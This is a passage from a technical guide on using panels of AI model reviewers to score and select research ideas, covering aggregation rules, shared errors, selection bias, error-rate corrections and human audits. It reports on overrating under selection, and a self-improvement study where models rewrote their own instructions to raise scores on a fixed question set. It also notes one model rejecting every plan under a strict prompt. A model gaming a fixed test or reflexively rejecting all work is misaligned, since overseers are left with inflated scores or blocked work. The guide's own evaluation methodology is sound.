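3. Calculate the correlation between the errors of every pair of models, average these, and put the result into the formula for *n*.
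4. Choose the best single model using half the ideas, then compare it with the panel on the other half.

The last step matters most because it compares the panel with one good model. Choosing the best model and testing it on the same ideas would make it look better than it is.

Fifty ideas give only a rough estimate. For one pair of models, a measured correlation of 0.39 on 50 ideas has a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.60. In Kohli's data, the effective number stabilized after about 200 items. The owner should repeat the calculation after replacing a model.

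The ratio of the effective number of reviewers to the actual number falls as a panel grows, so Kohli's advice to be cautious when it is below half is misleading as a general rule. At a correlation of 0.391, a panel of nine fails this test with a ratio of 0.24, although it is slightly better than a panel of three, which passes with 0.56. Asking how much the next reviewer would add is more useful. In the nine-model panel, the first five models supplied 90% of the effective number, and the last four added only 0.22 to it.

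Three to five models from different developers, all with about the same measured accuracy, are a sensible starting point for the 200 ideas. If one model is clearly better than the rest, the owner can take the scores from it alone and use the others to look for objections. The owner decides separately how to combine the models' verdicts and whether one serious objection should count as a veto.

After that, a human expert is likely to add more than another model. Suppose three models' errors correlate at 0.4 and an equally accurate expert's errors are independent of theirs. Averaging all four scores gives an effective number of 2.5. Without the expert, adding more such models could only approach that number. Real experts probably share some mistakes with the models, which would reduce the gain. At $25 a review, having an expert read every idea would be expensive, but expert reviews of the 30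 highest-ranked ideas would cost $750.

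## Combining the verdicts of several reviewers

An owner with several reviewers needs an aggregation rule to turn their verdicts into one decision. Suppose five reviewers score the two-language idea out of 10, and the pass mark is 6. Four give it 7, 7, 7 and 6. The fifth gives it 1, because the plan uses the chatbot's own English answers as the answer key and so could never show that any of those answers is false.

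| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.6 | Reject |
| Median | 7 | Try it |
| Majority | 4 of 5 pass it | Try it |
| Veto by one serious objection | 1 objection | Stop until someone has checked the plan |

If the fifth reviewer is right, following the majority vote means a researcher will spend about 100 hours on an experiment that can't succeed. If that reviewer has misread the plan, following the mean score means rejecting a reasonable idea. A reader can tell which is the case from the plan but not from the scores.

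### Averages, and what one bad score does to them

The mean is the most precise of these rules when reviewers' errors are about equally large, follow a bell curve and fall evenly above and below the truth. Harsh and lenient reviewers don't meet the last condition. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents reviewed the same 117 papers, and the most lenient scored them 2.8 points higher on average than the strictest. Replacing the strictest with the most lenient in a panel of three would raise the average score by about 0.9 points, enough to change many decisions at a fixed pass mark.

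Leniency does less harm to a ranking than to the scores themselves, as long as the same reviewers score every idea. A missing review can distort the ranking. If three reviewers give an idea 3, 5 and 6, its mean is 4.7, but without the strictest review the mean is 5.5. Subtracting each reviewer's average from its scores before combining them removes most of this effect.

The median is the middle score, so one extreme score can't move it far. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of models' legal advice, uses the median of three judges' scores for this reason. When it excludes a judge because the same company made the model under test, it averages the other two scores. A check of 168,383 sets of three scores found that, in the two categories that need the most professional judgment, the mean would have differed from the median by more than 0.05 in over half of cases. The check doesn't show which rule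 is more accurate.

The median is also somewhat less precise than the mean. If three reviewers' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the typical error is 0.58 points for the mean of their scores and 0.67 for the median.

Accepting that loss protects the panel against a reviewer that breaks down. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) found that models sometimes return scores the software can't read, which it then records as zeros. The average failure rate was 0.6% on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where the smallest model failed 33% of the time. They prove that a single faulty reviewer can push a mean arbitrarily far from the truth. A ten-point scale limits the damage, but replacing one of five 7s with a false zero still lowers an idea's mean to 5.6.

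Their remedy is the geometric median, which extends the median to reviewers that score several qualities at once. It finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the reviewers' sets of scores:

1. Start from the mean.
2. Weight each reviewer by 1 divided by its distance from the current point.
3. Recompute the average with these weights, and repeat until it stops moving.

Comparing reviewers' scores on all criteria together catches a reviewer whose scores look normal one at a time but not in combination. Suppose an idea deserves 2.5 out of 5 for both novelty and soundness, and a faulty reviewer gives it 0 for novelty and 5 for soundness. Either score alone is possible, but the pair is far from the other reviewers' scores.

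Acharya and colleagues tested the rule with 13 models on three benchmarks, replacing up to half of the scores with faulty ones. The rule did about 19% better than the mean when the faults mixed up qualities in this way. It did 10 to 1,000 times better when the faulty scores were far outside the scale, but a simple check for impossible scores would catch those too. The mean did best when the errors were ordinary random ones. The rule needs a majority of working reviewers, so it fails if two reviewers in a panel of three are faulty. It also doesn't protect against a bias that most of the panel shares.

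An owner should first have the software mark unreadable reviews as missing and request them again. After that, the plain median is enough for most panels that give a single score.

### Majorities and weighted votes

A majority vote counts each reviewer's verdict equally, however strong it is. It works best when the reviewers are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models judge whether answers were correct, then tested all ten possible panels of three from the five best models. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model.

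A weighted vote gives more say to reviewers with better records. If their errors are independent, the best weights follow from each reviewer's sensitivity (here, the share of sound plans it approves) and specificity (the share of flawed plans it rejects). Each approval multiplies the odds that the plan is sound by

sensitivity / (1 − specificity),

and each rejection multiplies them by

(1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

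In the soundness test by Ho and colleagues, the average model approved 91.8% of sound plans and 74.0% of flawed ones. An approval therefore multiplies the odds that a plan is sound by 1.24, while a rejection multiplies them by 0.32, so one rejection outweighs five approvals. If 120 of the 200 ideas are sound, each idea starts with a 60% chance of being sound, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Four approvals and one rejection lower that chance to about 53%, so a 4–1 vote in favour from lenient reviewers is slight evidence against an idea.

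Weighting reviewers by accuracy requires a set of ideas with known answers, and it helps little when reviewers make the same errors. On the main task in Kohli's nine-model study, this weighting raised the panel's score only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates each reviewer's weight without needing any known answers. It starts by treating the majority verdict on each idea as correct and measures each reviewer's error rates against those verdicts. It then uses the error rates to recalculate the probability that each idea is good, updates the error rates using those probabilities, and repeats until the numbers barely change.

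The method assumes that reviewers err independently, so it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Suppose three of five reviewers overrate ambitious ideas. They often agree with one another, so the method rates them as the most reliable and gives less weight to the two reviewers who were right.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared Dawid–Skene with majority voting on six datasets, using panels of 11 to 20 small models. Dawid–Skene was 3 to 10 points more accurate on three datasets, about 1 point less accurate on another, and 15 points less accurate on the other two. In Kohli's study it scored 70.7%, below majority voting. An owner would need labelled ideas to know which outcome to expect, and those labels could be used to measure the reviewers' error rates directly.

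### Letting a few objections decide

If reviewers approve nearly everything, their rare objections carry most of the information. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule based on this. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged all the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

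Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. A majority vote of all 14 models caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four objections were enough to reject an item, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

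Those rates look better than they are because most items are valid. Out of 1,000 items, 75 would be invalid. The four-vote veto would stop 23 of these and let 52 through, while the majority vote would stop 14. The veto would also stop 42 valid items.

A lower threshold would catch more invalid items but also reject more valid ones. A single-vote veto, which rejects any item that at least one model objects to, would have caught 74% of the invalid items. But it could also have rejected up to 42% of the valid items, because all 14 models correctly passed only 58% of them. No voting rule could have caught the remaining 26% of invalid items, because no model objected to them.

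*LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary by the university group AICET, describes a larger benefit. It reports that the worst error in estimating what share of a model's feedback is valid was 17.6% for a single model, 14.8% for a majority vote and 2.8% for the veto. Much of the majority vote's error came from missing or unreadable verdicts, and its worst error fell to 4.8% once the researchers had repaired most of them.

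An estimated share can also be accurate while many individual verdicts are wrong. In the example of 1,000 items, 925 are valid and the veto passes 935, so its estimate is off by only one percentage point, but it misjudges 94 items. An owner choosing which ideas to try needs the individual verdicts to be right.

The four-vote threshold may not suit research ideas. Jain and colleagues chose and tested it on the same labelled feedback, using models from 2025 or earlier. Feedback on a short program is usually either right or wrong, whereas experts often disagree about a research idea. Some reviewers are also harsh rather than agreeable. GPT-5.4 rejected every plan when given the strict prompt in the soundness test, so giving it a veto would leave no plan to pursue.

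The right threshold depends on the reviewers' error rates. Suppose five reviewers each object to 40% of flawed ideas and 10% of sound ones, and their errors are independent.

| Objections needed to reject | Flawed ideas rejected | Sound ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 41% |
| 2 | 66% | 8% |
| 3 (majority) | 32% | 1% |

For an owner who needs only ten good ideas out of 200, a threshold of two objections looks like a good compromise here. The rules would differ less if reviewers made the same errors, so the owner should set the threshold on labelled ideas and test it on others. Unusual ideas may also attract more objections than familiar ones, so a veto could remove some of the ideas most worth trying. It is safer to let an objection stop an idea only if it points to something a person can check, such as an earlier paper or a contradiction in the plan.

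### Rules that allow for shared errors

Suppose three nearly identical models approve an idea and two unrelated models reject it. A majority vote approves the idea 3–2, but a rule that counts the three near-copies as about one vote rejects it 2–1.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, learn such relationships from the votes. They borrow the Ising model from physics, which describes how neighbouring magnets influence each other. If *v*ⱼ is 1 when reviewer *j* approves and 0 otherwise, the probability of a pattern of votes is proportional to

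exp(Σ *h*ⱼ*v*ⱼ + Σ *w*ⱼₖ*v*ⱼ*v*ₖ),

where the second sum covers every pair of reviewers. Each *h* measures how readily a reviewer approves, and each *w* measures how strongly two reviewers tend to approve together. The fullest version has separate values for good and bad items, so the way reviewers agree can itself be a clue to quality.

Ignoring links between reviewers' verdicts can cause large errors. In one example with three reviewers, a rule that assumes independence gives an item with a particular pattern of votes a 97% chance of being good, when the true chance is 4%. The example is extreme, because two of the three reviewers approve bad items more often than good ones, and the pattern appears in under 1% of cases.

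The gains on real data are smaller but still substantial. Six models judged whether passages answered a question, whether comments were toxic and whether summaries were correct.

| Task | Plain majority | Weighted vote | Model of shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 68% |

The researchers mainly compare the method with other voting rules, not with the best single model. The method also needs a lot of data. With six reviewers, the fullest version requires estimating 42 values of *h* and *w*. The researchers used 1,000 to 3,000 items per task, so two hundred ideas would probably be too few.

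Zhao and colleagues' method, CARE, instead looks for hidden factors that influence many reviewers at once. It treats one as quality and the others as shared biases, such as a preference for length. On review data from ICLR 2024, its average error was 1.96 points, compared with 2.27 for the mean and 2.61 for a majority vote. CARE's error was 14% lower than the mean's, but it is still large on ICLR's ten-point scale.

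By default, this version of CARE treats the strongest pattern the reviewers share as quality. If the reviewers all respond more strongly to ambitious phrasing, it will measure phrasing instead of quality. Having people score some of the ideas can guard against this and show which version of the method to use. The choice matters because on one dataset of human preferences, one version beat the majority vote by 7 points while the other trailed it by 8.

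### When a jury is no better than its best member

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested panels of newer models in September and October 2026. The judges included three language models and the decision model Jev. They applied rubrics to essays, chatbot replies and other short texts from seven benchmarks with human labels. The median of the judges' verdicts never significantly improved on the most accurate judge.

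The language-model judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts on its most confident mistakes, about twice the share expected if their errors were independent. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels, because when several people had rated an item that Jev got confidently wrong, they had usually disagreed.

The study also tested a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and passes only its uncertain cases to a second model. Cascades that started with Jev and used a second model from the same fast, low-cost tier beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight. Cascades often saved money, but the first model never passed on its confident mistakes, and the second model would have repeated most of them anyway.

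### Sending approvals to a check against sources

If agreement can hide shared mistakes, a panel's agreed verdicts need checking as well as its disputed ones. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, first test a panel on claims known to be false. They call it high-risk if it meets three conditions:

- The judges' misses have an average correlation above 0.15.
- All the judges accept the same false claim more than 1.5 times as often as independent errors would predict.
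- Chance would produce that many unanimous mistakes less than 5% of the time.

The judges of a high-risk panel then look again at every claim the majority accepted, this time with a trusted source. Rejections stand.

Zhou and Lin tested this with three small open models and factual claims in which they had changed a number or a name. Without sources, the panel accepted 42.7% of the claims with false numbers and 11.9% of those with false names. With the extra check, it accepted none. Checking only the claims on which the judges disagreed would still have let through 20.1% and 3.5%, because it would have missed the false claims that every judge accepted.

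The panel had already rejected about 40% of the true claims, and the check does not cover rejected claims, so these were lost. Giving the judges sources for every claim would have recovered all of them, but it would have taken about two to three times as many source-based calls.

The sources also have to be good. When a weak keyword search supplied the sources for scientific claims, false acceptances fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 59.5% to about 30%. Stronger judges still needed sources. A panel of larger models accepted 44 of 190 false scientific claims without sources and 2 when it had the full abstracts.

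The risk test adds little for most owners. When it flags a panel, the procedure is the same as checking every accepted claim, and it flagged the panel in most trials on realistic claims. It consistently cleared the panel only on an artificial set of self-contradictory claims. An owner can skip the test and check every accepted claim.

For the two-language idea, such a check could confirm whether published work supports the premise that false answers differ between languages. This kind of routing is better for checking an idea's factual premises and its claim to novelty than for judging its promise, because no source can show whether an untried method will work.

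### Giving reviewers different jobs

The judges were worse at catching the self-contradictory claims when they had sources. They accepted 1.3% of these claims without sources and 13.8% when they judged every claim with a source. A reviewer comparing a claim with a source can overlook a fault in the claim's own logic, which is a reason to have separate reviewers check the sources and the reasoning.

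*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work this way. It splits a finished paper into claims and sends each claim to the relevant specialist agents. One searches the literature, one redoes derivations, one compares the paper with its code, and one checks whether the experiments support the conclusions. Another agent runs the code where it can. The system then labels each claim supported, flawed, questioned or unverified.

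On 300 papers, FactReview wrongly marked 6.8% of the problematic claims as supported, compared with 15.3% for OpenAI's Codex, a general-purpose agent with the same underlying model, instructions and budget. FactReview also correctly marked slightly fewer of the good claims as supported, 77.6% against 81.7%. It found 76.4% of the problems, and removing the literature specialist lowered that by 14.6 points. The test may favour FactReview somewhat, because annotators built the list of claims by correcting one produced by FactReview's own software.

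In FactReview, a model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, and a program then applies fixed rules to label each claim. When Yue and colleagues had a model apply the same rules to the same evidence instead, the share of problematic claims marked as supported rose from 6.8% to 12.4%.

Giving reviewers different roles doesn't guarantee that they will contribute different evidence. In *AstroReview* (2025), a system that reviews telescope proposals, reviewers beyond the second mostly repeated earlier comments. The system's strongest setup, in which another model weighed the reviews, was right about only 46% of deliberately weakened proposals. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes a stricter separation. One reviewer checks an analysis against the written methodology, while another never sees the methodology, the checklists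 or earlier feedback, so those documents can't lead both reviewers to the same mistake.

Which specialists matter most depends on how the test measures success. *ScholarPeer* (2026) measured how often its system's review beat a rival's. Removing the agent that asks and answers detailed questions about the paper reduced that rate the most, by 26%, while removing the literature review reduced it by only 6%.

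Specialists also need a different aggregation rule. If the only reviewer who checked the answer key objects, four approvals from reviewers who never looked at it are no reason to overrule the objection. Scores from reviewers with the same job can be combined into a mean or median, but each specialist should be able to stop an idea without the others' agreement, provided it cites evidence.

For the 200 ideas, the owner could average several models' scores for promise and send the top 30 to three specialists, who would separately check the literature, the experiment plan and the resources needed. Suppose any specialist can stop an idea, and each wrongly stops 10% of sound ideas. If their mistakes are independent, together they will stop 27% of sound ideas, or about eight if all 30 are sound. A person could check those eight rejections in about four hours, at half an hour each.

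## Auditing the process and the ideas it selects

The reviewers ranked ten of the owner's 200 ideas highest. Before spending about $27,000 to try them, the owner needs to know how good the ten are likely to be and how many good ideas are among the other 190. The owner can't answer either question from the reviewers' scores, because the owner already used those scores to choose the ten.

### What selection does to scores

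Let merit mean how well an idea would turn out if someone tried it. Suppose that scores and merit each follow a bell curve and that expected merit rises in a straight line with score, as it does when the two are jointly normal. The average score of the top 5% is then

φ(1.645) / 0.05 = 0.103 / 0.05 = 2.06

standard deviations above the mean, where 1.645 is the cutoff for the top 5% and φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. The expected merit of those ideas is only

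*r* × 2.06

standard deviations above the mean, where *r* is the correlation between score and merit.

The last column of the table again assumes that 20 of the 200 ideas would succeed, and that these are the 20 with the most merit.

| Correlation of score with merit | Average score of the ten | Expected merit of the ten | Expected successes among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.06 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2.06 | 0.8 | 3 |
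| 0.6 | 2.06 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 10 |

A reviewer with a correlation of only 0.4 would triple the number of successes, which is a strong argument for using one. But error would account for 60% of the ten ideas' lead in score, and most of the ten would still fail.

Nobody knows the right value of *r* for research ideas. The closest figures are correlations with experts' opinions, which were at most 0.35 in the study by Bao and colleagues, 0.51 to 0.59 for the best judges in *IdeaScientist*, and 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra in the test by Liu and colleagues. The correlation with results could be much lower. If it were negative, as Jiang's imperfect measure of later impact suggests for novelty scores, the top ten would be worse than ten ideas picked at random.

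The bell curve is also an approximation. If a model gives 40 ideas the same top score, it hasn't identified a top 5%, and the gain will be smaller than in the table.

### Scoring the chosen ideas again

An idea can reach the top ten because it is good or because the reviewers overrated it, so overrated ideas will be more common in the top ten than among all the ideas reviewed. The original scores include the errors that got the overrated ideas chosen. A reviewer who played no part in the selection will also make errors, but those errors didn't affect which ideas were chosen.

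Suppose the first reviewer's scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the ten chosen ideas average 8.1. If a second reviewer uses the scale the same way and its scores correlate with the first's at 0.5, we would expect it to give the ten an average of about 6.5, with the drop due to selection alone. The second reviewer might also be harsher, so it should score some randomly chosen ideas too, to show how it rates ordinary ones.

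As with panels, a model from another developer is a better choice than a second run of the same model, but it will probably still score the ten ideas too high because the two models share some errors. Experts are better still, though the execution study by Si and colleagues showed that they too can overrate untried ideas.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 14 benchmarks that rank AI models. They ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The top model's score was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points. A correction based on re-ranking the models on many random samples of tasks reduced the error to 0.73 points.

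Selection can inflate a top score by as much as the progress a ranking seems to show. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, Xu and colleagues estimate that selection added 0.9 points to the leaders' score of 79.2%. Seven of the 13 records set on that test in 2025 beat the previous record by less than this. The tasks also couldn't separate the top 13 of the 173 models. An owner can adapt the method by using half of the reviewers to choose the ten ideas and reporting the scores from the other half.

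Repeated selection needs the same care. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), small language models rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

Testing the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the bias in the measured improvement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Fresh reviews also remove systematic exaggeration, but a small sample of them still gives an imprecise estimate. If a system has rewritten an idea several times to raise its score from one reviewer, the final score should come from a reviewer that saw none of the earlier versions.

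### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

A reviewer may give verdicts instead of scores. Suppose a model passes 160 of the 200 ideas, and the owner wants to know how many of the 200 are good. The answer depends on the model's sensitivity, here the share of good ideas it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad ideas it rejects. Its passes come from both groups:

pass rate = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

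Solving for the true share of good ideas gives

true share = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, roughly the rates of the lenient judges in the study by Jain and colleagues, then a pass rate of 80% means that about 24% of the ideas are good (0.05 / 0.21). Only about 48 of the 200 ideas would be good, and the 160 passes would include 46 of them.

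This model would pass 75% of the ideas if none were good and 96% if all were. Because that range is only 21 points wide, a one-point change in the pass rate moves the estimated share of good ideas by almost five points. Small mistakes in the error rates can shift the estimate by similar amounts. If the owner measured specificity on 50 bad ideas, the 95% interval around 0.25 would run from about 0.15 to 0.38. In the table, only the specificity changes, while the sensitivity and pass rate stay the same.

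| Specificity | True share of good ideas |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 24% |
| 0.30 | 38% |
| 0.35 | 48% |

A specificity below 0.20 would give a negative share, which is impossible and would mean that at least one of the inputs was wrong.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the combined uncertainty. Write *P* for the pass rate, *t* for the true share, *a* for sensitivity and *b* for specificity. If the model judges *n* ideas, and the owner measured its error rates on *g* good ideas and *h* bad ones, the variance of the estimate is about

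[*P*(1 − *P*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)²*b*(1 − *b*)/*h* + *t*²*a*(1 − *a*)/*g*] / (*a* + *b* − 1)².

With labels for 50 good and 50 bad ideas, the standard error is 26 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the true share runs from 0% to about 75%. Nearly all the uncertainty due to the labels comes from the specificity estimate, so the owner should use most of the labels on bad ideas. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind to find the best split.

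In this example, the owner would do better to ignore the model and have experts label 100 of the 200 ideas, chosen at random, which would give the true share to within about 8 points. Lee and colleagues found the same for comparisons of chatbot answers, where none of seven model judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the correction to beat the same number of human labels. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad items must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can do better. The correction is most useful when someone has already measured the judge's error rates on many similar items.

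Using the same reviewer error rates for different idea generators is risky, though. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the biology answers of two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate. But after a correction that used the same error rates for both models, the estimates placed Gemma 3 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and the intervals ruled out a tie. The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's. An owner comparing two idea generators should therefore measure the reviewer's error rates separately for each.

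### Checking the rejected ideas

Trying the ten chosen ideas shows how many of them work. It can't show how many good ideas the reviewers rejected.

*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) describes a hypothetical conference in which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts read only those 200 and accept 120. The 60% acceptance rate doesn't show how many good papers the reviewers missed. They may have found anywhere from 13% of the acceptable papers, if all 800 unread papers were acceptable, to 100%, if none were.

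Recording who nominated each paper narrows the range. Of the 120 accepted papers, each reviewer nominated 30 that the other two missed, each pair nominated 6 that the third missed, and all three nominated 12. Among the papers the third reviewer did not nominate, the second found 36 acceptable ones, and the first also found 6 of those, or one in six. If the first reviewer found one in six of all such papers, the 36 it found imply a total of 216. The two reviewers found 66 between them, which would leave 150 acceptable papers that no reviewer nominated.

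Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how often they recatch marked ones. It assumes that the reviewers find papers independently. If they tend to find and miss the same papers, as model reviewers do, they overlap more than independent reviewers would, and the calculation underestimates the total. In that case, there are at least 270 acceptable papers, and the reviewers missed at least 150 of them. The 120 they found are at most 44% of the total. The assumption can also fail for specialists who each cover a different field, since they overlap little even when they miss nothing.

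A fourth reviewer of the same kind could add at most 30 acceptable papers. Experts would have to read a random sample of the 800 rejected papers to estimate how many were acceptable without making assumptions about the reviewers. A sample of 192 would give an estimate within 50 papers of the true number, with 95% confidence.

For the 200 ideas, the owner could pay experts $750 to read 30 of the 190 rejected ones, chosen at random. Even if the experts found none worth trying, as many as 16 good ideas could still be among the 190. The sample should include ideas rejected at each stage, because a faulty novelty check can discard a good idea before any panel sees it. Having each reviewer nominate its own top ideas and recording the nominations also helps, because an average score doesn't show which reviewer found which idea.

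Trying rejected ideas gives better evidence than reading them, but it takes a lot of resources. If three of the top ten ideas succeed and 17 good ones remain among the 190 rejected ideas, testing five of those at random would probably produce no successes. An owner who runs the process repeatedly can reserve one trial in every round for a rejected idea and combine the results over time.

### Combining human and model labels

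Experts may be able to label only 50 of the 200 ideas, while a model can judge them all. Prediction-powered inference uses both sets of labels. It starts from the experts' result and adjusts it if the model's verdicts suggest that the 50 ideas were unusual:

estimate = *E* + *w* × (*M*₂₀₀ − *M*₅₀).

Here *E* is the share of the 50 that the experts call good, *M*₅₀ is the share of the same 50 that the model passes, and *M*₂₀₀ is the share of all 200 that it passes. The weight *w* depends on how closely the model's verdicts follow the experts'. For the lenient model above, the best weight is about 0.24.

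Suppose the experts call 26% of the 50 ideas good. The model passes 84% of those 50 but only 80% of the full 200, which suggests the sample was slightly better than average. The estimate becomes 26 + 0.24 × (80 − 84), or about 25%. The model's leniency doesn't distort this estimate, because it raises both pass rates and cancels out in the subtraction.

This method also works better with a weak judge than the error-rate correction does. As the judge gets worse, the weight shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies more on the experts' labels. But the labelled ideas have to be a random sample of the ideas in question. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate can be biased if the share of good items in the labelled set differs from the share in the full set, whereas the error-rate correction allows for that difference.

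Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many human labels such methods can save. If the model's verdicts correlate with the experts' at ρ, each expert label can do the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many items the model judges. For the lenient model, ρ is only about 0.22, so 50 expert labels would do the work of 53 at most. If the correlation were 0.59, they would do the work of up to 77.

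Dorner and colleagues also proved that when a judge is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task, ρ² can't exceed one half, so such a judge saves at most half the human labels. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge is right about 90 of the 100 answers. If the judge catches seven of the ten wrong answers and misses three, its other seven mistakes must be objections to correct answers, so seven of its 14 objections are wrong. Half of any objections it raises will be wrong, however its ten mistakes are divided between missing wrong answers and objecting to correct ones.

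In the experiments, the saving stayed below one half except when leading models judged a much weaker one, and it was often far smaller. The proof covers yes-or-no verdicts on randomly sampled items. It also assumes that at least half of the evaluated model's outputs are good, so only the general formula applies to a generator whose ideas succeed 10% of the time. The saving can also be larger when outputs are much easier to check than to produce, as with a reference that either exists or doesn't.

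A judge can also agree with experts most of the time without saving any labels, for example by passing everything.

### When to pass a case to a person

All these estimates describe groups of ideas. For a single idea, the owner has to decide whether to accept the model's verdict or ask a person.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a rule for deciding when to accept a model's verdict, using cases that people have already judged. The owner first chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and the model gives a verdict and a confidence for each labelled case. The owner starts with a confidence threshold that accepts only the most confident verdicts, then lowers it step by step as long as the labelled cases show, with a chosen level of certainty, that agreement on the accepted verdicts is at least the target. The model then decides new cases above the final threshold,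 and the rest go to a stronger model or a person.

Because of the safety margin, the owner needs at least 22 labelled cases above the threshold to be 90% certain of at least 90% agreement, even if the model got every one right.

The model's stated confidence is a poor guide to how often people agree with it. When GPT-4 Turbo compared chatbot answers, its stated confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues instead showed the model examples of choices by up to five people and had it predict each person's verdict. They treated disagreement among the predictions as a sign of doubt, which reduced the gap to about 10 points.

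The target was 85% agreement with people on chatbot answers. A chain of three models decided 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials, about the rate the method guarantees. Setting GPT-4's threshold without a safety margin met the target in only 54% of trials. People agreed less with each other on the cases the models left undecided. These models are old and chatbot answers are easier material than research, so an owner reviewing research should expect more undecided cases. The guarantee covers agreement with people, not truth, and holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones.

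Unanimity among model reviewers is a weak reason to skip human review. On the main task in Kohli's study, 9% of unanimous answers were wrong. Chang and Zhang prove more generally that if reviewers share a way of seeing the items, no amount of data on their agreement is enough to distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one. In their conference example, the nominations would have looked the same whether the experts later accepted all 200 papers or none.

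An owner should therefore check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. If 9% of them are wrong, checking 30 gives about a 94% chance of finding at least one mistake. A person should also review unstable verdicts, serious objections raised by only one reviewer, and all ten chosen ideas regardless of their scores. Three experts per idea would cost $750, a small fraction of the cost of trying the ideas.

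The owner should include the cases that people decided when reporting overall results. Dorner and colleagues warn that leaving out the cases a judge declines can bias the result, since those cases may be better or worse than the rest.

### What to report

Anyone who publishes a result that models have reviewed should give readers enough detail to judge the review:

- The exact version of each model, the dates and settings, the number of runs, and which model produced the work.
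- The full prompts and rubric, what the reviewers could search or open, and the rule that combined their verdicts. The report should say whether anyone changed these after seeing results.
- How the reviewers handled order in paired comparisons, how often reversing the order changed the winner, and what happened to those pairs.
- Agreement with people on the same kind of item, with the number of items and experts, a 95% interval, and the ceiling set by the experts' own disagreement. For verdicts, this means sensitivity and specificity, and whether the published pass rate is raw or corrected. For a panel, it includes the effective number of reviewers.
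- How many items the system produced, how many each stage removed, and what fresh reviewers thought of the ones it selected.
- The share of accepted, rejected and unanimous items that people audited, how they chose the sample, and what they found.
- Failures, including unreadable reviews, planted errors that the reviewers missed, and selected ideas that did not work.

The main results for the 200 ideas could fit in a few sentences: "Three models scored 200 ideas. We tried the top ten, and three worked. Experts who had not seen the scores gave those ten an average of 6.5, compared with 8.1 from the models. The experts also read 30 of the 190 rejected ideas, chosen at random, and thought two were worth trying."
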